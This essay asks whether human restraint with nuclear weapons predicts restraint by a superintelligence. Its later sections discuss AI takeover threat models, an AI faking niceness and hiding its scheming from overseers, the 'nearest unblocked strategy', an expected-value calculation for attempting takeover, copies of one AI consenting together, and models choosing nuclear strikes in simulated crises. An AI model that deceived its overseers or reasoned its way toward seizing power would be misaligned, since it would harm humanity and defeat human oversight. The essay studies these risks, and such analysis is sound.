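In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, hardly anyone thought Snow was exaggerating. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling tried to explain why Snow was wrong. He focused mostly on conflicts in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The table shows the main wars he mentioned.

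| War | Side with nuclear weapons | How the war went for that side | Nuclear-armed backer of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | Near defeat, then stalemate | Soviet Union |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States | Withdrew without winning | Soviet Union, China |
| Suez front, 1973 | Israel | Heavy early losses, then recovery | Soviet Union |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union | Withdrew without winning | United States (weapons only) |
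| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | Won | None |
| Gulf, 1991 | United States | Won quickly | None |

By the summer of 1950, American and South Korean forces in Korea had retreated to a small area around the port of Pusan, and they seemed in danger of being unable to hold it or escape. They recovered, but then China entered the war and drove them back again. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use the atomic bomb, and Truman did not use it.

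President Eisenhower's administration talked much more freely about using nuclear weapons. In 1954, officials discussed dropping three small atomic bombs to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In 1955, when China was threatening the island of Quemoy, Eisenhower said he saw no reason why such weapons shouldn't be used against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". China did not invade, so nobody found out whether he meant it. Schelling thinks Eisenhower was trying to change people's attitudes and had not yet decided to act.

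Soviet restraint in Afghanistan impressed Schelling most. The Soviet Union faced a costly and humiliating defeat there, yet he never read or heard any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons to avoid one. He said few Western experts of the 1950s or 1960s would have predicted that. He was less confident that restraint would have held in the Gulf War. If Iraq had devastated American troops with chemical weapons, he thought the president would have been strongly tempted to reply with nuclear weapons, because those were the unconventional weapons American forces had trained to use.

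The table also shows that the nuclear powers may have held back for practical reasons, which weakens this evidence. In Korea and Vietnam the nuclear power was doing badly enough to be tempted, but its opponent had a nuclear-armed backer that might have retaliated or widened the war. Britain in 1982 and the United States in 1991 faced opponents with no such backer, but they were winning with ordinary weapons. The Soviet war in Afghanistan comes closest to combining a serious temptation with little risk of nuclear retaliation, since the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war over it. But the Soviet army was fighting scattered guerrillas in the mountains, so it is hard to say what a nuclear weapon would have achieved.

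### Fear, taboo and reputation

Deterrence means holding back from an act for fear of retaliation. It is the obvious reason the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other once both had large arsenals, and Schelling accepts it for that case. It may also have contributed to American restraint in Korea and Vietnam, because the opponents' backers might have retaliated. It doesn't explain Britain's restraint in the Falklands, and it explains little of American leaders' hesitation in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and no good way to deliver them to America.

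Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a nuclear taboo explains much of the restraint in using nuclear weapons. She defines it as a de facto prohibition on using them first. The taboo is the shared belief that using them would be wrong, rather than the mere fact that nobody does. It covers all nuclear weapons, including ones smaller than the largest conventional bombs, and people expect that anyone who breaks it will face a new and dangerous world.

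Tannenwald's evidence comes from how leaders talked about nuclear weapons, treaties that restrict them and changes in military planning. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, America's senior military officer, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. Instead, their use became less acceptable. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb, which stigmatised nuclear weapons over the American government's objections. By her account, a tentative taboo emerged before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s, so mutual fear can't have been its only source.

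The best evidence for this view comes from an opponent of the taboo, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who told colleagues in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. He had no reason to invent a restriction he found so inconvenient. But his complaint doesn't show whether American leaders themselves thought using the weapons was wrong or only worried about how other people would react.

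The political scientist T. V. Paul favours the second possibility and describes a tradition of non-use. He argues that leaders hold back largely because breaking the tradition would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. President Johnson's remark in 1964 that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 peril-filled years" fits this account well. Schelling took the remark to imply that the years of non-use were an investment that grew more valuable over time and that a single explosion would destroy.

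We would need a case in which a leader could use a nuclear weapon without anyone finding out to tell conscience from concern for reputation. No such case has ever existed, because nuclear explosions are hard to hide. The distinction would matter a great deal for an agent that didn't need to care what others thought of it.

Nuclear weapons may also have been less useful than they look. In 1967, physicists advising the Pentagon studied their use in Vietnam and found that the weapons would offer no decisive advantage, and that America would have more to lose if its enemies were given similar ones. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff look into nuclear options. He later wrote that seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division dispersed in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

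This explanation fails in cases where a nuclear weapon would have worked. Schelling asks what would have been so terrible about a nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea, or a nuclear shell fired at an invasion fleet. These would have been effective and killed few civilians, but most officials came to treat them as out of the question. Some of them reasoned that there is a clear line between using no nuclear weapons and using some, but no obvious place to stop after that, which is the same reason a recovering alcoholic gives for refusing one small drink.

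Each of these explanations fits some cases, and in most wars several of them applied at once. This overlap is a problem for the restraint argument. When a leader had four reasons not to use the bomb, we can't tell which would have been enough alone, so we can't tell what an agent with only one or two of them would have done.

### Asking the public

If ordinary people thought nuclear weapons were never acceptable to use, they should refuse to support a nuclear strike even when it would work better than the alternatives. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by giving Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. They asked whether the president should destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, which would kill about the same number of civilians. When each option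 had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about 51 per cent preferred the nuclear strike.

Most people preferred to avoid nuclear weapons when using them offered no advantage, but many of them abandoned this preference when it did. If the preference were a real taboo, changing the costs and benefits of breaking it shouldn't easily change whether people think breaking it is wrong, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don’t Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains in discussing an early draft.

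In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a choice like the one Truman faced. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and the war that follows stalls. America can march on Tehran and expect to lose 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike on Mashhad to the march when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill two million, about 48 per cent still preferred it, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

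In another version, conventional bombs would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred bombing, compared with 56 per cent for the nuclear strike. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of how much people minded the nuclear weapon itself. It is small compared with the share who preferred bombing despite the civilian deaths.

Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill later found that support for nuclear use in Britain, France and Israel also depended heavily on military effectiveness. Other results are more encouraging. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with questions about ethics and international law, and found that norms against targeting civilians made people less willing to support a strike. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians opposed even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area, so concern for civilians can't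 have been the reason.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that experiments of this kind use made-up scenarios with no political stakes. Respondents who approve a strike on Mashhad also know that it won't happen. The more serious limitation is that the public has never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who took part were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they didn't want to look like warmongers. Leaders may therefore be more cautious than voters. But the surveys make it hard to believe that public revulsion alone would have stopped a president who thought a nuclear strike would win a war.

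### The taboo in 2025 and 2026

No state has broken the tradition, although several have strained it. Russia has made repeated nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in November 2024 it widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use. It has not carried out the threats, even though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons of its own. But Ukraine has nuclear-armed backers, as the United States' opponents did in Korea and Vietnam.

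In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, but neither used its nuclear weapons. The following month the United States used very large conventional bombs to attack an Iranian nuclear site deep inside a mountain, although some experts had doubted that any conventional bomb could reach it. A nuclear weapon therefore had a plausible military use there, and Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

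The agreements on nuclear weapons are in worse shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A few months earlier, President Trump had announced that America would resume nuclear testing. In 2005 Schelling said he knew of no stronger argument for the treaty banning all nuclear tests than its potential to deepen the revulsion against nuclear weapons, so he would presumably have seen renewed testing as a setback.

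The weapons are also becoming more accurate. America's B61-12 bomb can explode with the force of as little as 300 tons of TNT, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older missiles but might kill as few as 700 with precise, low-yield weapons. Such weapons remove part of the reason for restraint if governments have held back because nuclear weapons kill indiscriminately. They should make no difference if governments consider any nuclear weapon unacceptable, but no government has yet had to find out which explanation is right.

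### Near misses

A government that does not want a nuclear war may still start one by mistake. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre when a computer indicated that America had launched one missile, and then four more. Protocol required him to report an attack to his superiors, who might have ordered a counter-attack. Petrov had a "funny feeling" about the alarm. As Luisa Rodriguez recounts in her introduction to an interview about AI and war, he reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. A Soviet satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

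The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was another close call. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

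Brookings' *How Unchecked AI Could Trigger a Nuclear War* examines the Cuban crisis, Petrov's alarm and a NATO exercise later in 1983 that alarmed the Soviets. In each case, it concludes, a human being showed better sense than the official doctrine of the day. (Language models have so far been much readier to go nuclear in simulated crises, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports.)

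People held back every time, which suggests that restraint is more than official policy, since Petrov and Arkhipov were not heads of government and had minutes or hours to decide. But the outcome also depended on who happened to be on duty. Petrov later said that he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were all professional soldiers who might have reported the attack as real. His superiors might then have waited for radar to confirm it, in which case less depended on him than the story suggests. Either way, the record is probably due partly to luck.

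### What eighty years can rule out

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 3.7 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would have been about one in 4,600. So the record is strong evidence against Snow's "mathematical certainty". If we follow the usual statistical convention and reject any hypothesis that gave the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance, we can rule out annual risks above about 3.7 per cent. We can't rule out 1 per cent, which would have given about a 45 per cent chance of 80 years without nuclear war.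 But even that risk would mean a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next century.

*Artificial Intelligence as Exit Strategy* concludes that nuclear war will come sooner or later unless the risk falls over time. This is right if the risk stays constant. If it instead started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent.

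Most of those 80 years are also no evidence of how states treat opponents who can't retaliate, because in most years no nuclear power was in a war where it might have wanted to use the bomb. The six wars in the earlier table are a better sample. If the chance of a nuclear power using the bomb had been 20 per cent in each war, there would have been a 26 per cent chance that it wasn't used in any of them. The chance per war would have to be above 39 per cent to bring that below 5 per cent. Six wars are too few to show that restraint is reliable, and adding the war against Japan would make the record look worse.

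Learning from survival is also difficult because only survivors can study the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called a version of this problem the "anthropic shadow". People are likely to underestimate the risk of a catastrophe if they wouldn't have been around to look back on it. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war was either 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent. Eighty years without one are more than ten times as likely at the lower figure, which would normally be good evidence that the risk was low. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, every historian who looks back will find a peaceful record whichever figure is correct, so on this view the record is no evidence at all.

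Not everyone accepts that conclusion. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen and survives when they fire. The prisoner would be sensible to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed being hit. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risk was low.

The dispute matters less to the restraint argument than it might seem. Dropping three small bombs at Dien Bien Phu would have left nearly everyone in the world alive to know about it. The selection effect can therefore hide how close the superpowers came to destroying each other and everyone else, but it can't explain why we see no nuclear attacks since 1945 on states without the bomb. The argument depends most on cases where a nuclear power held back from attacking such a state, and there are few of them.

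### Gas and germs

Poison gas provides a few more cases. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of it and didn't use it on the battlefield. Schelling notes that Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied forces there, never seems to have suggested treating gas like a bullet. But Iraq later used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used it in the civil war that began in 2011. So a widely shared norm against a terrible weapon can fail, and it failed against the Kurds and the Syrian rebels, who were much weaker than their governments and couldn't retaliate on anything like the same scale.

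In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

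As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war, so by the standard applied to nuclear weapons, it showed restraint. But it had broken its promise on an enormous scale for almost two decades. Foreign governments could see only that it had not attacked, and they could not be sure what it was preparing to do.

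## Which sources of human restraint an AI would share

The restraint argument assumes that whatever held governments back would also hold back a superintelligence. Governments feared retaliation and needed allies. Their leaders had consciences and reputations, and had to rely on officers like Petrov, who could think for themselves. An AI might share some of these sources of restraint and lack others.

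### The AI is the state, not the bomb

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often treat the AI as the weapon. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give ten reasons superintelligence is a harder problem than nuclear weapons. A bomb isn't smarter than humanity, doesn't copy or improve itself, and makes no plans, so a country that builds one owns it. Engineers can roughly calculate its power, and making one in a laboratory doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 more a week later. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to rebuild. No investors are paying to multiply the world's stockpile by ten every year. Nearly everyone agrees that the weapons kill people, and the major powers work hard to avoid nuclear war.

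The list is a good reply to the claim that people will keep AI under control because they have kept nuclear weapons under control. It is not a reply to the restraint argument, which compares the AI with a government that has nuclear weapons. Governments make their own plans, so the fact that bombs don't is no objection to that comparison.

A few items on the list still matter once we make the right comparison. Unlike a government, a superintelligence might copy itself 100,000 times in a week and redesign itself to be cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that even the most selfish leader knows a nuclear war could kill him and his family. An AI with copies in many places may not have that worry.

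### What each cause requires

The table lists six causes of human restraint. The last column says what happens to each one as the AI becomes more powerful.

| Cause | What would have to be true of the AI | As the AI becomes more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Others could destroy something it values, even after it struck first | Weakens |
| Need for other people's work and goodwill | It could not replace people with machines or copies of itself | Weakens |
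| Social emotions | What others feel or think matters to it for its own sake | Need not change |
| Learned norms | It follows them even when nobody is watching | Need not change, but it finds more ways round them |
| Limited wants | It gains little from having more | Weakens if taking more becomes safe |
| Decisions that need many hands | It relies on helpers who might refuse | Weakens |

Fear of retaliation is the easiest source of restraint for an AI to share because it doesn't require emotion. The coffee robot holds back whenever its chance of defeat is high enough. An AI would also have a lot to lose at first, since it would run in large buildings that can't move and need electricity, cooling and new chips. But retaliation deters an attacker only if the means of retaliating would survive the attack, which is why nuclear states hide missiles in submarines. People would need a way to wreck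 the AI's hardware that the AI couldn't find and disable first, and a superintelligence would be better at finding it than any human enemy.

Dependence on others also restrains an agent without emotions. No ruler has ever governed alone, and an AI would at first need people to run its power stations and chip factories. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that this dependence would last. In a reply to a reader, he argues that anyone who could make one AI with John von Neumann's abilities could almost certainly make a million, all cooperating and thinking at superhuman speed.

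Horses show what can happen to animals when people stop depending on them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. People felt no new hostility towards horses, but they bred fewer of them and sent many of the rest to slaughter because feeding them no longer paid.

The causes that work by making restraint advantageous would therefore be weakest in the case people fear most, where an AI is much stronger than everyone else. If such an AI held back, it would probably do so because of its own goals.

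### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns by reinforcement. It has dozens of built-in rewards, including ones that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. One of them, which he calls Approval Reward, depends on other people, and he thinks that what people want depends on this peculiar feature of the human brain.

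Suppose a man is talking to Zoe and they are paying attention to each other. He feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. He then starts to feel the same reward when she isn't there and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching, and why they shun those who break them. He even thinks it is how most people manage to save for a car, because although saving is unpleasant, they feel proud of it immediately and can tell their friends.

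Someone could try to give a robot the same pride by secretly pressing a reward button whenever it follows the rules. Byrnes expects that the robot would want people to notice it following the rules, because being noticed earned the reward, and that it would break the rules when it was sure nobody could tell. Approval Reward, unlike the button, responds to a person's own thoughts rather than their actions. A man who plans to betray a friend can hide the plan from her, but his brain still makes him ashamed as soon as he imagines her finding out.

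If Byrnes is right, human conscience is largely a concern for what others think that has spread to cases where they will never know. This would help explain why it is so hard to tell whether conscience or concern for reputation stopped presidents from using the bomb. But an AI might care about its reputation as a means to other things and have no conscience at all. It would then behave well only as long as its reputation was useful.

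Other researchers have reached similar views about people. Daniel Sznycer, a psychologist who studies pride, describes it in Estrada's report for the University of California, Santa Barbara, as "an internal reward that draws us towards" acts that make others value us. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread as a result. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that lead people to pick up the norms around them, follow them and punish those who don't.

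Byrnes's own mechanism is more speculative. He traces Approval Reward to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, some of which, he says in the discussion under *Social drives 2*, are to his knowledge "not yet known to science". A reader there also questioned whether Approval Reward could explain why people punish each other. The reader argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if others already see it as a sign of valuing honesty, so the practice must have started some other way. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary quarrels, as when one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and they get angry because each is in the other's way. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at someone's behaviour is a sign of disliking it, and people can then use anger to show their friends what they stand for.

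His conclusion about AI doesn't depend on these details. If people follow norms for their own sake because of something specific in their brains, a machine without it won't automatically do the same, however clever it is.

### Learning norms from human writing

Byrnes says that whether an AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how the AI works. If its abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning, programmers would have to write the reward into its code, and nobody yet knows how. Even if they did, the reward might not work in a system that had never grown up with a human body among other people.

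Language models are a more hopeful case, because they start by imitating people. *Foom & Doom 2*, also by Byrnes, explains that this imitation, unlike the human kind, needs no motive. Training a model on a text whose next letter is "a" makes it more likely to produce an "a" in the same place, so it copies what people write, including their kindness. Humans imitate only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, or avoid it because someone he despises does.

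Byrnes also describes how a person with no social feelings would see Ahmed queueing for ice cream. This person would learn that people who stand in the queue get ice cream, but he wouldn't feel that he ought to queue. He could understand exactly what Ahmed was thinking and still push in front of him if he could get away with it.

A language model might therefore acquire human norms more directly than a child does. This is the best reason to expect an AI to share our restraint, especially the nuclear taboo, because so much human writing expresses horror at Hiroshima.

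But the taboo covers only one kind of weapon. The firebombing of Tokyo killed about as many people as an atomic bomb, and no similar taboo developed against incendiary bombs. An AI that had absorbed only the nuclear taboo could respect it and kill people in some other way. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* acknowledges a more general version of this problem. An AI with a long-term goal and rules against certain acts might look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the plan closest to the forbidden one that its rules allow. The AI would need to share the reason for the taboo, which is that mass killing is terrible by any means.

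### Why Byrnes expects the niceness to fade

Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly nice and that their niceness is mostly not an act, but he argues that a superintelligence would be different. Random actions would never build a successful company or found a new science, so an AI that does either must have some way of finding the actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says there are only two ways that work in practice. The AI can imitate skilled humans, or it can search for whatever actions will bring about the results it wants.

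Searching for ways to get results tends to turn mild aims into extreme ones. An AI that aims to make a person happy may conclude that the surest method is to drug him. An aversion to lying becomes an aversion to being caught lying. By "sociopath" Byrnes means an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die and will lie or steal whenever that benefits it, so he is not predicting malice.

Byrnes doubts that imitation could take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humans started with stone tools and invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. If millions of language models were sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, they could do the same only by continuing to learn from their own ideas. They would also need some test of which ideas to keep, or their mistakes would pile up. Over the centuries, that test would influence them more and the original human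 writing would influence them less. He concludes that either language models will never become superintelligent and some more ruthless design will, or they will become superintelligent by a process that removes their niceness.

Byrnes expects language models to fall short. That forecast is open to doubt now that OpenAI says its models can solve hard, open-ended problems over long periods. But his argument allows for the possibility that he is wrong, so the more important question is whether an AI could keep learning without losing its scruples.

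*Foom & Doom 2* describes how an AI might lose human restraints. After a model has learned from text, most of its nice behaviour would last if circumstances changed, because most people's would. Developers then train it to behave in ways that human raters like. This removes rudeness and nonsense, but raters can't distinguish lasting niceness from the kind that ends when an opportunity arises, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Finally, developers train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. This rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the share of ruthless behaviour. He calls this an oversimplified sketch and has not measured the shares.

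He also uses partly invented numbers to illustrate how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. Before training, a model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Learning from text raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, and later training raises it to 30 per cent. The first step is an increase of 47 orders of magnitude, and the second is an increase of only about two and a half. On this measure, nearly all of the model's ability comes from imitation. But if the later training favoured ruthlessness as strongly as it favours correct proofs, it could raise the frequency of ruthless behaviour from 0.1 per cent of attempts to 30 per cent.

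### The replies to Byrnes

The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who says that almost none of the minds we have met, human or artificial, are ruthless sociopaths. The optimist also argues that people rarely go more than a small step beyond what others have already done, and that language models can take such steps too. Byrnes answers that the small steps add up, and that humans collectively built the modern economy from nothing.

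Some of his readers gave better replies. One thought it more likely than not that developers could keep an AI's good character by continuing to train it while it learned. The reader argued that people's existing values shape how they learn. Someone who gets better at achieving results also notices when the results conflict with what she cares about, and this keeps her ambitions in check. Byrnes's test for new ideas could include a test of character in the same way. Byrnes had asked where the training data for all this would come from, and thought that many people who work on language models assume the problem will be solved without asking how. The reader's proposal answers him in outline, but it requires the test of character to stay accurate while the AI changes into something its designers have never seen.

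Another reader pointed out that we could all have evolved to be sociopaths, but most of us didn't. People wanted trustworthy allies and were good at spotting fakes, so sincerity worked better than pretence. Developers who select AI systems for trustworthiness might get the same result without copying anything in the human brain. They can also watch everything an AI does, test it in invented situations and partly inspect its workings, which our ancestors couldn't do with potential allies.

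Byrnes disagreed because he thinks pretending is easy for anyone clever enough, much as we can switch between discussing the plot of a television series and discussing its actors. In his view, people find lying draining because they have social feelings, and an AI without such feelings could simply ask itself what its overseers were looking for. Overseers who caught it scheming and trained it not to might teach it to hide its thoughts better. He also pointed out that programmers normally write an AI's reward function themselves, so it doesn't come from a long evolutionary search as the human one did.

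Selection produced sincere kindness in people, but it did so among creatures of roughly equal intelligence. The reader accepted that AI systems would cause trouble if they became cleverer while the checks on them stayed the same, but expected the checks to improve along with the systems. Selecting for good character, as dog breeders do, works only while those selecting can tell whether it is real or faked.

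Neither side thinks that every possible superintelligence would be ruthless. Byrnes says there is probably a method for building a powerful AI that isn't ruthless, partly because humans are capable and mostly not ruthless, and he is trying to find it. He claims only that a superintelligence built before anyone found such a method would be ruthless by default.

### Limited wants and a little kindness

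Many powerful people don't try to take all the power they could, because they would gain little from it. A second house is worth less to someone than the first, and a tenth is mostly a burden. An AI could have the same reason for restraint even if its goals had no upper limit, as long as each further gain was worth less to it than the one before.

Suppose an AI controls one unit of resources and could try to take over the world. It would end up with a million units if it succeeded and a thousandth of a unit if it failed. If every unit is worth the same to it, it should try whenever its chance of success is above about one in a million. Now suppose instead that each tenfold increase is worth the same as the last. Success would then gain it six tenfold increases and failure would lose it three, so it should try only if its chance of success is above one in three. This AI is much more cautious,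 although it too would take over if it were sure to win.

Diminishing returns help even more if the AI cares about people at all. In a footnote to *6 reasons*, Byrnes observes that an agent with two desires that both have diminishing returns would keep dividing its resources between them. If it gave 99 per cent of the weight to paperclips and 1 per cent to human welfare, it would spend 1 per cent of its resources on humans. For an AI that controlled the solar system, that would be vastly more than humanity has now. Without diminishing returns, if a unit of resources did as much for either desire, the AI would spend everything on paperclips.

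Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about us even this much. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they warn against assuming that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and will leave people a fair share of the future. They think an AI could easily have preferences somewhat like ours that did us no good. It might like good conversation, for example, and find that it could build better conversationalists than us. The 1 per cent protects humans only if it is for humans and for what is good for them.

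### Many hands

A president who orders a nuclear attack needs officers to pass on the order and crews to carry it out. Any of them could refuse or hesitate, as Arkhipov reportedly did. Byrnes thinks human institutions work largely because something like 99 per cent of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself. A few corrupt judges or soldiers can do damage, but the others can catch them. He doubts that any set of rules could hold if everyone, including the enforcers, was looking for a profitable way to break them.

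A superintelligence might not need human helpers, because it could use copies of itself, and copies tend to agree. Suppose five officers must all consent to an attack, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The probability that the attack goes ahead is 1 in 32. If the five are instead copies of one AI that all reason alike, they all refuse or all consent, so the probability rises to 1 in 2.

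This kind of restraint is most plausible in a world with many AI systems that have different goals and are built by rival companies. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that other systems would recognise the ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them, so the ruthless ones would lie and cheat but never gain enough power to take over. This works only if some systems are not ruthless and can tell which ones are. Byrnes expects all superintelligent systems to be ruthless. He added that a ruthless AI would act cooperatively when that benefited it, unless other systems could read its mind.

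Even if AI systems did keep each other in check, they might not protect humans. In 1884 and 1885 European governments met in Berlin, with no Africans taking part, and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules helped them avoid fighting each other over it. King Leopold II of Belgium gained control of the Congo, where his agents forced people to collect rubber, and probably millions died. The European powers restrained each other because each could harm the others. For a balance among AI systems to help us, at least one strong system would have to be on our side.

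### How the strong have treated the weak

The restraint argument uses one case of unequal power, between states that had nuclear weapons and states that didn't. Humans have also had enormous power over animals, and the results are much less encouraging. We have left gorillas with a small part of the forest they once had, and we keep billions of chickens in sheds because it is a cheap way to produce meat. Most people have nothing against gorillas or chickens. Chickens are also useful to us, so being useful to a stronger party does not guarantee good treatment.

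Relations between species give a more hopeful picture. People protect bees because they pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because it is easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, but nobody has tried to exterminate them, and most of us never think about plankton. Even rival criminal gangs, which have few scruples, usually divide up a city instead of fighting until one is destroyed. Across all such relations, catastrophes are rare. Greater power arguably doesn't change this, because it would make it easier for an AI to avoid us as well as to kill us.

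That argument has some force when two parties are in each other's way and the stronger one must choose between fighting and avoiding. It works less well when the stronger party is indifferent. The engineer who floods the anthill never considers whether to fight the ants, and the more powerful he is, the larger the valleys he can flood. Counting species doesn't help the argument either. Jellyfish have done well mainly because we don't live in the sea or want much of what they need. Humans live on land and depend on sunlight and a mild climate, so if Soares is right about what a superintelligence would use, we would be more like the gorillas.

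Conquered peoples are a closer comparison in one way, because they could speak to their conquerors and the conquerors had ordinary human feelings. One reader cited the Congo and Caesar's conquest of Gaul to dispute the idea that humans are not ruthless. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to his friends and cruel to his enemies isn't a sociopath. But he agreed that an AI could likewise treat humans callously without being a sociopath.

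*Social drives 1* explains how normal people can do this. Their sympathy fails if they pay no attention to the victims, don't see them as people, regard them as enemies or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the victims are doing fine. Sympathy even gives them a motive to do these things, because watching someone suffer hurts and looking away stops the hurt. Approval Reward has a similar limit. People want the approval of friends and those they admire, but they don't care whether birds approve of them. An AI with perfectly human social emotions might feel them mainly towards other AI systems.

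The record with conquered peoples is mixed, however. The United States had complete power over Japan after the surrender in 1945, and it then helped rebuild the country's economy. Even some animals have benefited from restraint. Whaling fleets killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, and then most countries stopped, although the whales could not force them to. By then people had substitutes for whale oil, and many had come to care about whales.

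To predict whether fear or dependence would restrain a superintelligence, we should look for a case with a similar gap in power. Argentina had no nuclear weapons in 1982, but it could still sink several British warships, and Britain also had allies whose opinion it cared about. The gap between humans and gorillas is much closer to what people mean by superintelligence, and fear of gorillas has done very little to restrain humans.

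Neither comparison helps much in predicting what the AI would want, because humans and governments got their motives from evolution and history, while an AI would get its motives from training. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* points out that animals could have prevented factory farming if they had been able to make early humans care about animal welfare. Unlike those animals, we have some influence over what an AI will value.

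But influence of this kind can go wrong even when it seems to have worked. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people whose purpose is to serve ants. They hunt down an anteater and return to their colonies deeply satisfied. Later the ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans don't know whether this calls for a response, and they are "not especially troubled". They keep doing their tasks well while the colonies collapse.

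## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

If language models learn the nuclear taboo from human writing, they should be slow to use nuclear weapons. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by having models lead imaginary countries or advise real ones in simulated crises, and counting how often they choose nuclear weapons. These experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of the restraint argument.

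### The first experiments

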